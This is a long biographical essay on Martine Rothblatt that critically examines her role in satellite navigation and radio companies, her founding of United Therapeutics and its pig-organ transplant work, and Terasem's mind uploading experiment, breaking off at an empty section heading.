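# Martine Rothblatt: from satellite companies to digital immortality

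## Legal training and the satellite companies

Martine Rothblatt (born 1954) is an American lawyer and entrepreneur. She worked on satellite navigation and satellite radio in the 1980s and 1990s and founded the drug company United Therapeutics in 1996. She earned a doctorate in medical ethics in 2001 and, from the early 2000s, campaigned for mind uploading and for legal rights for conscious software. Mind uploading means reproducing a particular person's mind in software, which nobody has yet done. It is one of the hopes of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond biological limits, including death. In an interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss (*The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*), Rothblatt described transhumanism more mildly, as roughly the idea that people can transcend some human biological limitations.

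Most accounts of the satellite years trace back to Rothblatt herself, through interviews or the biographies that speakers' bureaus and award-givers publish. They tend to call her the founder of SiriusXM and the creator of PanAmSat. Both labels are partly right, but other people founded, financed or ran these companies alongside her, and she left the satellite radio company ten years before subscriptions went on sale.

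### UCLA

Rothblatt left the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) after her second year and travelled through Europe, the Middle East and East Africa. In the summer of 1974 she reached the Seychelles, where NASA had a satellite tracking station on a mountaintop. She told Ferriss that she asked the engineers there whether a satellite could broadcast to the entire Earth, and one said that if the satellite were powerful enough, the receiver could fit in the palm of a hand. This trade-off between satellite power and antenna size was important to her later work. A weak signal from space needs a big dish, but a more powerful satellite can reach an antenna small enough to fit on a car.

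She went back to UCLA, changed her major to communication studies and wrote a thesis on direct-broadcast satellites, which transmit straight to the audience's receivers instead of through a ground station. An astronomy class introduced her to Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist whose book *The High Frontier* argued for large human settlements in space. She joined a space-settlement group that followed his ideas, and she wrote about satellite law for its newsletter. O'Neill, whom she called her hero, became her client a few years later.

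Rothblatt received her bachelor's degree in 1977 and her law degree and MBA, taken in a joint programme, in 1981, according to the university's own records. UCLA Alumni's *Martine Rothblatt '77, J.D. '81, M.B.A. '81* (2018) gives all three dates in its title, and UCLA School of Law's *UCLA Law* (2015) also puts her in the class of 1981. Transgender Map's *Martine Rothblatt*, a short online biography, instead dates the bachelor's degree to 1976, the law degree to 1979 and the MBA to 1980.

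While in that programme, she published on the law of satellite communications. When UCLA's chancellor, Gene Block, presented her with the university's highest medal in 2018, he credited her with five articles, while UCLA's news report on the ceremony lists four papers in peer-reviewed journals. The counts could both be correct if one of the five articles was not peer-reviewed. She also wrote a business plan for the satellite division of Hughes, then a large satellite manufacturer. The plan, called PanAmSat, was for a satellite to serve several Latin American countries at once using spot beams, which concentrate a satellite's power on chosen areas instead of spreading it over a hemisphere. Hughes did not adopt the plan.

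### Frequencies come before satellites

Rothblatt, a lawyer with no engineering degree, ended up running satellite companies because that business depends on legal decisions about who can use which radio frequencies. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place drown each other out, so governments divide up the radio spectrum in advance. A decision by a regulator or treaty to reserve a band of frequencies for a given service is called a spectrum allocation. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes that decision for private users. Satellite signals also cross borders, so an operator usually wants a matching allocation in the international radio treaties.

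After the allocation, the regulator writes technical rules for the new service and then licenses particular companies to use the band. Until then, a company can own a working satellite but have no right to transmit. If the service is a new kind, somebody has to persuade the regulator that it should exist, usually over the objections of whoever already has the frequencies.

Rothblatt learned this trade working for established companies. The Washington law firm Covington & Burling hired her in 1981 to represent television broadcasters before the FCC. According to *Martine Rothblatt, Ph.D*, an Academy of Achievement profile that includes a 2019 interview, she left the firm in 1982 to study astronomy at the University of Maryland while keeping up an FCC practice. She helped the National Academy of Sciences protect the "quiet bands" that radio astronomers need to detect faint signals from deep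 space, and she represented NASA on its tracking and data relay satellites. In the interview she calls herself a "spectrum geek" and claims to know the government's frequency chart as well as other people know the map of the fifty states. Leahey and Ziegler (2014), in the *Fortune* profile *Polymath Martine Rothblatt turns to transplants*, also list NASA and the television industry among her early clients.

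### Geostar

O'Neill invented the Geostar system and brought Rothblatt in to handle its business and regulatory side in the early 1980s. *Geostar* (O'Neill, 1986), a journal article mainly about aircraft, sets out the design. The system would show pilots their position, warn them of terrain and possible collisions with other Geostar-equipped planes, guide their approaches to runways and carry short two-way messages.

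A ground station sends out an interrogation signal many times per second, and a satellite relays it to everyone in range. Each user carries a small transceiver with its own identification code, built in at the factory. The transceiver's reply travels back through the satellites to the ground station. Radio waves move at a known speed, so a computer on the ground can use the timing of the replies to work out where the transceiver is and send that position back to the user. O'Neill said the satellites have no intelligence and simply pass signals along. He calculated that six satellites and three ground stations could serve the whole world apart from the extreme polar regions.

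Geostar's design is close to the reverse of GPS, the American military's navigation system. A GPS receiver transmits nothing and calculates its own position from the signals it receives. In Geostar, the central computer does the calculating, so the handset can be cheap and the operator always knows where every user is. For a trucking company, that tracking is the selling point. In the chancellor's medal speech, UCLA credited Rothblatt's thinking with eventually giving the world GPS car navigation. That is wrong, or at best very loose, because GPS was a separate project with a separate design, and the US military had satellites up for it before O'Neill's company existed.

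Rothblatt's contribution to Geostar is easiest to believe on the regulatory side, because that work had a definite result. In September 1984 the FCC proposed frequency bands for a new category, the Radio Determination Satellite Service, in response, O'Neill noted, to a single company's application. The commission took its final action on the technical standards in April 1986, so within two years a small company had a legal category more or less tailored to it. Rothblatt was doing O'Neill's regulatory work at the time, and much of the application was presumably hers. The Academy of Achievement also credits her with leading the effort to win international agreements on orbits and frequencies for satellite navigation.

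By the usual account, Rothblatt became full-time chief executive in 1986. O'Neill's article refers to the FCC's April 1986 decision as past, and he still signed it as president and chief executive, so the handover probably came late that year. O'Neill led the company before she did, and even *Martine Rothblatt*, a page from her speakers' bureau, Macmillan Speakers, calls it O'Neill's company.

The system Geostar put into operation was much smaller than the one O'Neill had designed. Ronald Lepkowski's *Implementation of Geostar's RDSS System*, a status paper from inside the company, dated its first operations to 1988 and called the service "interim". The service used a relay on Spacenet III, a communications satellite belonging to GTE, rather than a satellite of Geostar's own, and its market was long-haul trucking. Lepkowski claimed it was the first regular satellite service to mobile users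 within the United States. In May 1990 Geostar commented to the FCC on a would-be competitor's application. Its filing, *In the Matter of the Application of Starsys, Inc* (1990), states that one of Geostar's subsidiaries held a licence in the new service.

Rothblatt left that year, and Geostar filed for bankruptcy in 1991. Yet her biographies at Macmillan Speakers and the Lifeboat Foundation, on whose advisory board she sits, both include, almost word for word, the claim that the satellite system she launched in 1986 continues to operate today, serving certain government agencies. The date has an innocent explanation. Geostar did get a first relay into orbit in 1986, on a different satellite, but it failed within months, which is why the company's own paper counts from 1988. The claim that the system still operates is harder to defend. In the 2019 interview, Rothblatt went further and told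 Academy of Achievement that the satellites themselves were still working, but communications satellites of the 1980s typically had fuel for about ten years. Some agency may well have gone on using equipment or methods that descend from Geostar's, but the claim is not worth much because neither biography names the agency or the satellite.

### PanAmSat

René Anselmo, the founder of the Spanish International Network, a Spanish-language television broadcaster, took up the business plan that Hughes had turned down. In 1984 he hired Rothblatt to help turn it into a company. Anselmo needed to send programmes between Latin America and the United States, but Intelsat, an organisation that member governments had set up, had a near-monopoly on international satellite traffic.

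PanAmSat was technically the most conventional of the four ventures, using an ordinary geostationary satellite to relay television and telephone traffic between ground stations. Its novelty was legal and commercial, since a private owner would compete with a treaty organisation. The company needed permission from governments with a stake in the monopoly, and someone willing to pay for a satellite before any large customer had signed up. Anselmo provided the money and led the company. When its first satellite was launched in 1988, Rothblatt had been running Geostar for well over a year.

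The Academy of Achievement profile gives both versions of her role. In its own narrative, Anselmo (whom it describes but does not name) took up the system she had proposed, and it became the first private international system "with Rothblatt's assistance". It also quotes *Forbes*, which called her the "creator of PanAmSat". The first version fits the dates better. She seems to have put the idea on paper first, and she did early legal and planning work, but Anselmo built the business. PanAmSat grew into one of the largest satellite operators in the world, and Intelsat, by then also a private company, bought it in 2006.

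### CD Radio, later Sirius

Satellite radio grew out of Geostar. If a satellite could send latitude and longitude to a moving truck, Rothblatt reasoned, it could send music. A driver could keep one channel for hundreds of miles, and somebody in Nebraska could hear jazz stations that otherwise existed only in New York or Los Angeles. In 1990 she set up a company, soon known as CD Radio, and petitioned the FCC to create the service. (Transgender Map dates the petition to 1987. That is three years before there was a company to file it, and 1987 was the year of the international agreement on navigation frequencies, so the two may have got mixed up.)

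Almost thirty years later, Rothblatt told the Academy of Achievement how she had answered the FCC's objections. Staff first told her that her idea would not work. She put a transmitter on the roof of the *USA Today* building, across the Potomac from Washington, set it to deliver the same signal strength as a satellite, and fed it from a local radio station's studio. She then drove the officials around downtown in her car while the radio played. They accepted that the technology worked, but objected that all the frequencies were already taken by users such as the military and the trucks that television crews use to send pictures back from the scene of a story. The law requires the FCC to allocate spectrum in the public interest, and she says she recruited more than 300 grassroots organisations, many of them rural or involved in search and rescue, to testify that giving the countryside the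 same choice of programmes as the big cities would serve that interest.

The last objection was about ownership. No company could control more than three channels in any one city, and Rothblatt was asking for a hundred channels everywhere. She proposed to charge for them, arguing that the ownership limits applied to free broadcasting and not to a subscription service. The FCC had already decided in 1987 that subscription television sent over the air was not legally broadcasting, so Rothblatt is probably giving herself too much credit when she says the officials had never thought of this. The argument was new only for radio, but it was a good one, and it also gave the company its business model.

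No one else's version of the rooftop test or the 300 organisations stands beside hers, and it is the kind of story that improves with retelling. The general shape is believable, though. Leahey and Ziegler also have her company as the first to seek frequencies assigned to television broadcasters for satellite radio, and they recall the radio industry scoffing that listeners would have to buy a whole new radio. (They did have to. The industry was right about that and wrong about whether people would do it.)

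Rothblatt stepped down as chairman and chief executive in 1992, before there was any licence or even a domestic allocation. This is the bigger problem with the usual story, repeated in the Academy of Achievement's profile, that she persuaded the commissioners to grant the licences. The FCC reserved the band, around 2.3 gigahertz, in 1995 and auctioned two licences in 1997. CD Radio bought one for about $83 million, and the other went to the company that became XM.

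Robert Briskman, an engineer who had also worked at Geostar, designed the satellite system and briefly succeeded Rothblatt as chief executive. David Margolese, a Canadian telecommunications investor and early backer of the company, took control later in 1992. He ran it for the next nine years, through the rest of the FCC proceeding, the stock market listing in 1994, the auction, the change of name to Sirius in 1999 and the raising of well over a billion dollars. In 2000 the company launched three satellites into elongated orbits that kept two high over North America at any given time, so that the signal came down steeply and buildings blocked less of it. Commercial service began in 2002. Sirius merged with XM in 2008 to form SiriusXM.

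Rothblatt founded CD Radio along with Briskman and Margolese, whom company histories often list as co-founders. She had the idea early and filed the petition asking the FCC to create the service, which had to happen before anyone could get a licence. The Lifeboat Foundation biography claims that she "initiated and led" the effort to get the FCC to create satellite radio. She did initiate it, and "led" is accurate up to 1992. Calling her the "founder of SiriusXM" leaves out a decade of other people's work, but Rothblatt uses the same shorthand. She told Ferriss that her daughter fell ill while she was running SiriusXM, and spoke of its 30 million subscribers as "we". She kept a large shareholding when she left, and the 1994 listing made her rich. She came to medicine by spending part of that money looking for a treatment for her daughter's lung disease.

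### WorldSpace

The year she started CD Radio, Rothblatt was also involved in WorldSpace, which aimed satellite radio at the countries that commercial broadcasters served worst. Much of Africa and Asia relied on noisy shortwave for anything beyond local stations. Much as the Seychelles engineer had described, WorldSpace planned to put powerful satellites over the equator and have them transmit dozens of digital channels straight to portable receivers, with no ground network in between.

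WorldSpace could not rely on the FCC alone, since nearly all of its listeners would live under other governments. It also needed an international agreement on frequencies, and in 1992 an international radio conference allocated some for satellite sound broadcasting. Rothblatt's biographies credit her with leading that effort. Well over a hundred national delegations take part in such a conference, each voting for its own reasons, so "leading" here can mean little more than being the most persistent outside advocate, though that could still have mattered a lot.

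Noah Samara, an Ethiopian-born lawyer who had worked with Rothblatt at Geostar, founded WorldSpace in 1990 and was its chairman and chief executive throughout. The Academy of Achievement does not mention him. It says Rothblatt left Geostar to create both WorldSpace and Sirius, and gave up the "leadership" of WorldSpace in 1997. Most likely, she was a co-founder who brought regulatory experience and early support, and Samara ran the company.

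WorldSpace launched a satellite for Africa in 1998 and one for Asia in 2000. Both satellites worked, but the business failed because the receivers cost too much for most of the people they were meant for, and too few of those who could afford one wanted to pay for a subscription as well. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2008, the year Sirius and XM merged. Sirius and WorldSpace can be read as a rough natural experiment, since they had much the same idea and overlapping founders, but Sirius served a rich market full of cars and WorldSpace a poor one full of shortwave sets.

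Rothblatt tried one more business that depended on radio spectrum before she turned to medicine full-time. In 1997, Sky Station proposed to beam internet service to cities from airships held above them in the stratosphere. The FCC set aside frequencies for that too, but the airships never went into service.

The most recent recognition of Rothblatt's technical work was her election to the National Academy of Engineering in 2026, according to United Therapeutics' *Martine Rothblatt Ph.D., J.D., M.B.A*. NASA's *Cosmic Origins Special Announcement* (2026) quotes the academy's 10 February release, which announced 130 American members and 28 international ones. Election is among the highest honours for an engineer, and Rothblatt's degrees are in communications, law, business and medical ethics. The academy elects each member for specific contributions, but her company's page does not mention hers.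 The academy may have elected her for satellite radio, or for her work on drugs, transplant organs or electric helicopters, fields in which she had spent three decades by 2026.

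## United Therapeutics and the doctorate in medical ethics

Pulmonary arterial hypertension (PAH) raises the blood pressure in the arteries leading from the heart to the lungs. The right side of the heart strains against that pressure until it fails, which kills the patient. In the mid-1990s about 2,000 Americans had the disease, by Rothblatt's count, and large drug companies expected too little profit from so few patients to pay for years of trials. Rothblatt says she founded United Therapeutics in 1996 because one of her daughters had PAH. The company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, opens with the same explanation.

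Rothblatt told Ferriss that she was running SiriusXM when the diagnosis came, but the diagnosis is usually dated to 1994, two years after she left that company. She was still involved in WorldSpace then.

### A lawyer's search for a drug

The story of the founding, as Rothblatt told it in that 2020 interview, rests mostly on her word. Her last biology class had been in high school. She started reading in the hospital library, with a dictionary and some anatomy textbooks, and then fell back on a habit from law school that lawyers call Shepardizing, after an index of court decisions named Shepard's. She looked up every source that a medical paper cited, then every source that those papers cited, and kept going for three, four or five levels until the references circled back on themselves. (Strictly speaking, Shepard's works in the other direction. It lists the later cases that cite a decision,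 so that a lawyer can check whether the decision still stands.)

In her search, she found a paper by a researcher at the drug company Glaxo Wellcome about a compound that had failed as a treatment for congestive heart failure. The paper's charts showed that the compound lowered pressure in the pulmonary artery but not elsewhere in the body. She wanted this effect because a drug that lowers blood pressure everywhere can be dangerous for someone whose heart is already under strain.

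Rothblatt went to Glaxo Wellcome's research site in North Carolina to ask for the drug. The paper's author had retired, and Bob Bell, the head of research and development, turned her down. He said the result was one incidental finding and the company only developed medicines that could bring in more than a billion dollars a year. But he added that she might be able to buy the compound if she had a real pharmaceutical company with real expertise.

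Over the next several months she set one up. She recruited John Vane, a Nobel laureate with past ties to Glaxo Wellcome, to head its scientific advisory board. Vane's laboratory had discovered prostacyclin, a molecule that relaxes the blood vessels of the lungs. She then went back to Glaxo Wellcome, where fifteen executives had to sign the same document. Glaxo Wellcome asked for $25,000 and 10 percent of anything she ever earned from the compound. Rothblatt thinks the executives agreed mainly to get rid of her. She also credits luck, because Bell's sister had developed a form of pulmonary hypertension in the meantime and Bell had started pushing for the deal from inside the company.

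The compound was treprostinil. Rothblatt's account of the negotiation leaves out that Glaxo Wellcome already had a drug for this disease, Flolan, which the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved in 1995. Flolan is a synthetic version of prostacyclin, which PAH patients have too little of, and treprostinil imitates prostacyclin too. Rothblatt told Ferriss that any given molecule has less than a one in a hundred chance of working in the human body, but treprostinil had much better odds because a similar drug already worked. Glaxo Wellcome may also have had a motive that she does not mention, since a second drug would have competed with Flolan for the same few patients.

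Rothblatt was still right about the opportunity, because Flolan was hard to live with. It breaks down in the body within minutes, so patients needed a continuous infusion through a tube into a large vein, which carries a risk of serious bloodstream infection. They also had to mix the drug themselves and keep it cold. Treprostinil lasts for hours in the body, is stable at room temperature, and can be delivered under the skin by a small pump.

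The FDA approved treprostinil for use under the skin in 2002, under the brand name Remodulin, and for intravenous use two years later. The evidence was modest. In the main trial of 470 patients, people who had taken treprostinil for twelve weeks could walk about 16 metres further in six minutes than people on a placebo. United Therapeutics words the approved use as diminishing symptoms associated with exercise. Most patients who take the drug under the skin have pain and swelling where it goes in, and headache, nausea and jaw pain are common, so it does not leave "the whole rest of the body alone", as Rothblatt put it.

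She also told Ferriss that treprostinil has saved thousands of lives. A twelve-week trial of walking distance cannot show this, but the claim may well be true, because Flolan reduced deaths in its own trial and the two drugs act in much the same way.

### Making money from a rare disease

Rothblatt thinks Glaxo Wellcome made two commercial mistakes, besides underrating the compound's chances. It did not expect health insurers to pay around $100,000 a year for a medicine at a time when an expensive one cost perhaps $10,000. It also treated the number of patients as fixed. If a drug keeps people alive, last year's patients are still taking it when this year's start. She compared them to satellite radio subscribers.

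Rothblatt needed both a higher price and more patients. Raising the price from $10,000 to $100,000 a year would increase revenue from 2,000 patients from $20 million to $200 million, a fifth of Glaxo Wellcome's threshold, so the rest had to come from more patients. Rothblatt says 50,000 Americans now live with the disease and attributes the increase to better medicines. Doctors have also become better at diagnosing it, and in 2021 the FDA approved Tyvaso, an inhaled form of treprostinil, for a related condition that affects at least 30,000 more people in the United States.

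United Therapeutics (2026) reported revenue of $3.18 billion for 2025, up 11 percent from the year before, and net income of $1.33 billion. The inhaled, infused and tablet forms of treprostinil brought in about $2.9 billion, or 91 percent, of that revenue, so the company still depends almost entirely on the compound it licensed for $25,000. Rich (2026), in *What United Therapeutics (UTHR) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports record revenue of $833 million for the third quarter of 2026.

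Rothblatt also says her company has paid Glaxo Wellcome more than $1 billion in royalties. At a 10 percent royalty, that would require more than $10 billion in sales. By a rough count, treprostinil sales had only just passed that total when she gave the interview, so her figure looks high unless the company paid the full rate the whole time.

Rothblatt told Ferriss that the healthcare system "doesn't really mind paying a lot of money" for a rare disease, because the total is small next to the cost of common illnesses. But the US government objected to how United Therapeutics kept patients on its drugs. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, usually makes patients pay part of the cost of a medicine. Congress required this partly to hold prices down, since a manufacturer that charges too much will lose patients who cannot afford their share. A manufacturer may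 not pay that share itself. If it could, it would give up a small copayment, collect the rest of the price from Medicare, and have no reason to charge less.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Drug Maker United Therapeutics Agrees to Pay $210 Million* alleges that from 2010 to 2014 the company gave money to a charity, which used it to cover the copayments of thousands of Medicare patients on the company's drugs. The department's settlement agreement identifies the charity as Caring Voice Coalition. A drug company may donate to an independent charity that helps patients with a disease, whichever drug they take. But the government alleged that United Therapeutics routinely got data on how much the charity had spent on each of the company's drugs and used the data to decide how much to give. It also alleged that the company kept needy Medicare patients out of its free-drug programme and sent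 them to the charity, so Medicare paid for drugs that the company gave free to other poor patients.

The company settled in December 2017 for $210 million, with no determination of liability. It also signed a five-year agreement that required outside reviews and made executives and board members certify that the company was following the rules. According to Medical Dialogues, company spokesman Andrew Fisher said United Therapeutics was glad to put the investigation behind it and focus again on developing life-saving treatments. He neither admitted nor disputed the allegations. The allegation about the free-drug programme is the hardest to explain innocently, because giving those patients the drug for free would have helped them just as much.

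### *Your Life or Mine*

Treprostinil does not cure PAH, and when the drugs stop working, the remaining option is a lung transplant. Far too few people donate lungs. One possible solution is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of organs or tissue between species, in this case from pigs into people. Rothblatt wrote a doctoral thesis on its ethics while running the company. Queen Mary, University of London awarded her the doctorate through its medical school in 2001, and she published the work as *Your Life or Mine: How Geoethics Can Resolve the Conflict Between Public and Private Interests in Xenotransplantation*.

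The conflict is about who bears the risk. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation is normally the one who may die of it, but a pig organ could also carry an animal virus into the patient. The organ sits inside the body, past the skin and other barriers that usually keep animal germs out, and the patient takes drugs that suppress the immune system so that it will not destroy the organ. A pig virus would therefore have time to adapt to human cells, and it might then spread to people who never agreed to the risk.

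People were worried about this when Rothblatt was writing. Pigs carry some viruses in their own DNA, so a farmer cannot get rid of them by keeping the animals clean, and in 1997 researchers in London showed that some of these viruses could infect human cells in a dish. HIV, which came from apes, was the obvious example of the harm a virus can do after a single jump between species.

Geoethics is Rothblatt's name for her approach to conflicts between private benefit and public risk from a new technology. Considering only the patient's consent ignores everyone else's safety, but if the public can forbid the operation, patients will die for lack of an organ because of an epidemic that may never happen. Her compromise, in outline, is to allow the transplants under international rules, because a virus that starts in one country will not stay there. The people who bear the risk must also get protection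 and some benefit in return.

Disease surveillance shows how such a bargain could work. Suppose everyone who sells or receives a pig organ had to help pay for a worldwide network of laboratories that looks for new infections. The network would catch a pig virus early, and it would also catch outbreaks unrelated to transplants. A villager far from any transplant hospital would take on a tiny extra risk from pig organs, but would benefit overall if the better protection against other outbreaks outweighed that risk.

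The argument is weak because nobody knows how likely a pig organ is to start an epidemic, or how bad the epidemic would be, so nobody can work out how much protection would make up for the risk. A fund that comfortably covers a local outbreak would be useless against another HIV. The villager has not agreed to the exchange either. A government or an international body has agreed on the villager's behalf, and many governments are poor judges of their citizens' interests. A defender of geoethics could answer that factory farming and air travel also expose everyone to new infections, and that nobody asks the whole world for permission or pays it anything. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to ban xenotransplantation outright, but it does not show that the bargain makes the public better off, because the size of the risk is still unknown.

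### Pig hearts and pig kidneys

Rothblatt's company entered the business in 2011 by buying Revivicor, a firm that breeds genetically modified pigs. The purchase gave her a financial interest in how the question in her thesis was answered.

NYU Langone Health, the New York hospital that has done most of the company's kidney transplants, lists ten genetic changes in the pigs now used for hearts and kidneys. Three remove sugars on the surface of pig cells that human antibodies attack at once, six add human genes that make rejection less likely, and one switches off the pig's receptor for growth hormone. Rothblatt told Ferriss that surgeons in early experiments had to put down the animals that received pig organs because the organs kept growing. She says the idea for the fix came from people with Laron syndrome, who stay short because their bodies do not respond to growth hormone.

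David Bennett was the first living person to receive one of the company's organs. He got a pig heart at the University of Maryland in January 2022 and died about two months later. His doctors found a pig virus in him, a relative of the human cytomegalovirus, that tests on the pig had missed. They could not say for certain why the heart failed, but the virus may have contributed. There is no sign that it infected anyone else, and this kind of virus probably cannot grow in human cells. A pig virus getting past screening is still the sort of event Rothblatt's thesis was about. The second recipient, Lawrence Faucette, had his transplant at the same hospital in September 2023 and lived for 40 days. His body had begun to reject the heart.

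In April 2024 surgeons at NYU Langone gave Lisa Pisano a pig kidney together with the pig's thymus, a gland where immune cells mature, which might help her body tolerate the organ. They removed the kidney after 47 days because her heart pump did not push enough blood through it, and she died in July. Towana Looney received a pig kidney that November, left hospital after 11 days and lived with the kidney for 130 days, a record at the time. Her doctors had to reduce her immune-suppressing drugs because of an infection, after which her body rejected the kidney and she went back to dialysis.

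When United Therapeutics (2024) announced Looney's operation that December, it described both heart transplants and Pisano's kidney transplant as "successful". All three patients had died by then. The word is defensible if it only means that the operation worked and the organ functioned for a while. These patients were very ill and had few other options, so their short survival is weaker evidence about pig organs than it would be in healthier people.

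The company's formal kidney trial, EXPAND, should give a better answer. The FDA cleared it in early 2025, and HCPLive (2025) reported a plan for six patients at first and up to 50 later. On 3 November 2025 the company announced the first transplant, which was again done at NYU Langone. Participants are between 55 and 70, have spent at least six months on dialysis and must not have other serious conditions such as advanced heart disease, which would have ruled out Pisano.

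Surgeons had to wait twelve weeks between the first transplant and the second. Once the first six patients are at least twelve weeks past surgery, an independent committee reviews the data and decides whether the study should continue. The main measurements come at 24 weeks and include patient and kidney survival, kidney function and quality of life. If the results are good enough, the company wants to apply for approval using an enlarged version of the same trial, without the usual separate phases.

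The trial also includes a small part of what Rothblatt asked for, since the company will follow every recipient for life and check for infections from the pig. Lifelong monitoring is hard to reconcile with the usual rule that research volunteers can quit at any time, because a recipient who stops turning up for tests may still be carrying a virus. The arrangement is still far from an international system that compensates the people at risk, because it consists of one company monitoring its own patients under one country's regulator.

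About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, but according to United Therapeutics there were only 22,000 transplants from deceased donors in 2024. The company named its rising spending on organs as one of the two main reasons its research budget grew to $550 million in 2025.

On 20 October 2026, United Therapeutics opened a building in Houston, its third for pig organs. Adkison (2026) reports in *This company pioneered transplants with genetically modified pig organs* that the site will focus on commercial production if federal approval comes. The company is therefore preparing to sell kidneys before anyone outside the trial knows how well they work. The trial's schedule allowed for a first safety review during 2026, but no patient results seem to be public as of early December.

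The best recent result comes from another hospital, Massachusetts General. The Biotech Times' *Eledon's tegoprubart anchors record one-year pig kidney survival* (2026) reports that a patient there has passed one year with a working pig kidney, helped by an experimental anti-rejection drug. That is nearly three times as long as Looney's lasted. Massachusetts General got its earlier pig kidneys from eGenesis, a competitor of United Therapeutics, so this one probably did not come from Rothblatt's pigs.

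## The Terasem Movement and its mind uploading experiment

Rothblatt took up mind uploading while she was running United Therapeutics. She and her wife, Bina, founded the first Terasem organisation in 2002, the year after Rothblatt received her doctorate in medical ethics. Terasem collects digital records from volunteers in the hope that future software can use them to revive each volunteer's mind. Rothblatt also designed an experiment to test whether a revival had worked.

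### What she read

Rothblatt's interest in very long lives seems older than her interest in computers. When Ferriss asked about her early role models, she named the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein and his recurring character Lazarus Long. In *Time Enough for Love* (1973), her favourite Heinlein book, Long is more than two thousand years old, and a conscious computer moves her own mind into a human body. Rothblatt also admires Octavia Butler, whose *Parable of the Sower* (1993) gave Terasem its name. Butler's heroine founds a religion called Earthseed, and "Terasem" combines words for "earth" and "seed".

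Rothblatt came to religious writers later, through a friend who was both a Jesuit and an FDA lawyer. He pointed her to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who thought human minds were converging on a single higher consciousness.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later became a director of engineering at Google, was the decisive influence on Rothblatt. In an interview with student journalists at Oberlin College, which Bok published as *Off the Cuff*, she said that his books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) had persuaded her completely. Only the first can have led her to found Terasem, since the second came out three years afterward. Kurzweil plotted the growing capacity of computers against estimates for the brains of an insect, a rat and a human. If capacity keeps doubling every couple of years, the curve passes the human level around 2030.

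Kurzweil's passage about the end of the universe affected Rothblatt most. Physicists argue over whether the universe will end in fire or ice, and Kurzweil objected that they leave out intelligence, which keeps finding ways around physical limits. Rothblatt felt that anyone smart enough to see this was probably also right about digitising consciousness. Her reasoning is grounds for taking Kurzweil seriously, but it isn't evidence that consciousness can be digitised.

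Her better argument was that if everything is made of matter, then someone who built a human brain atom by atom, with all the right connections, should get the same consciousness as a brain that grew from an egg and a sperm. Many people who study the mind would accept something like this. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) describes creating a non-biological mind either by replacing the brain part by part or by scanning it and loading the result into a computer. SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019) quotes Graziano, a neuroscientist, as holding that uploading violates no law of physics, though working out the details may take centuries.

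But all of these routes start from a brain, whereas Terasem's starts from what a person has said, written and filmed. Someone can accept every step of the atom-by-atom argument and still think that home videos and questionnaires leave out most of what is in a brain.

In a 2014 *Washington Post* profile that Access News Service (2018) reposted, Kurzweil in turn credited Rothblatt with "a perfect track record" in making her visions real. That overstates her record, since Geostar and WorldSpace both went bankrupt and Sky Station's airships never went into service. Kurzweil is also a longtime director of United Therapeutics, and Rothblatt was executive producer of a film based on his second book.

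### Three organisations and two websites

Bruce Duncan, who runs the Terasem Movement Foundation, described Terasem in Inside Philanthropy's *Not Just Sci-Fi* (2018) as the Rothblatts' third big idea, after Sirius and United Therapeutics. Terasem has three legal parts. Terasem Movement, Inc., in Florida, holds workshops, publishes journals and runs a website called CyBeRev. The foundation, in Vermont, runs a second website, LifeNaut, and looks after a robot. Terasem Movement Transreligion is the religious arm, and its members can keep any other religion they have.

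Terasem's four central beliefs are that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. The third means roughly that people are building God by making technology ever more powerful, knowledgeable and kind. *Health beyond the carbon barrier* quotes Terasem's description of itself as devoted to "diversity, unity and joyful immortality" by way of "geo-ethical nanotechnology". Terasem hopes to use nanotechnology, which means building things at the scale of molecules, to make new bodies for revived minds.

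Both websites are free and collect mindfiles, which are digital records of a person's mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values. LifeNaut members upload photographs, videos and writing, and can make a talking avatar of themselves. CyBeRev, short for "cybernetic beingness revival", relies more on questionnaires. Its members can respond to more than 100,000 personality statements compiled by William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist at the National Science Foundation. Responding to all of them at ten seconds each would take about 280 hours.

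Mindware is Rothblatt's name for software that would turn a mindfile into a working mind. The result would be a mindclone, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as a digital copy of your mind outside your body. Nobody has shown that any existing program can do this.

### The experiment

Rothblatt first described the experiment in a lecture in July 2007, which *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2008) printed. Terasem published that journal and she was its editor-in-chief. She gave two reasons for trying to store minds. People who die today of diseases that medicine may cure in ten or thirty years could skip the decades in between. Stored minds could also travel between the stars in much smaller ships and build themselves bodies on arrival, so that no local catastrophe could wipe out humanity. (The second reason would have pleased Gerard O'Neill.)

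In the 2007 design, two psychologists would separately interview a living person for 25 hours over a year. Later, two psychologists would interview the software in the same way. If the two teams compared notes and agreed, with a probability above 80 percent, that the consciousness was the same, the software would count as the person's continuation.

*The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment* (Rothblatt, 2012) describes the fuller version. It appeared in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, in a *Special Issue on Mind Uploading* edited by Goertzel and Iklé (2012). This version uses a stored record in place of the living person. Volunteers build their mindfiles now. Once someone writes plausible mindware, perhaps decades from now, Terasem runs it on a mindfile. Psychologists then interview the resulting mind for a year and judge whether it matches the person in the record. In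 August 2011, each website had about 500 participants.

The null hypothesis is that mindware running on a mindfile will not produce a mind that the psychologists judge to match the original person's. If they judge that the two match, the hypothesis is rejected. Rothblatt argues that this makes the project scientific by the standard of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence must be able to refute a scientific claim.

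It is hard to see what would refute this claim, though. It is about some future mindware, and the 2007 lecture explains what to do when a program fails. A candidate program reads the mindfile, extracts settings for that person's way of thinking and adjusts itself to fit. If the result shows no sign of autonomy, the programmers revise the mindware and try again, so a failed test counts only against that program. Retrying also makes an eventual success less convincing, because the team may only have found a program that is good at satisfying the psychologists.

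### Where the year of interviews comes from

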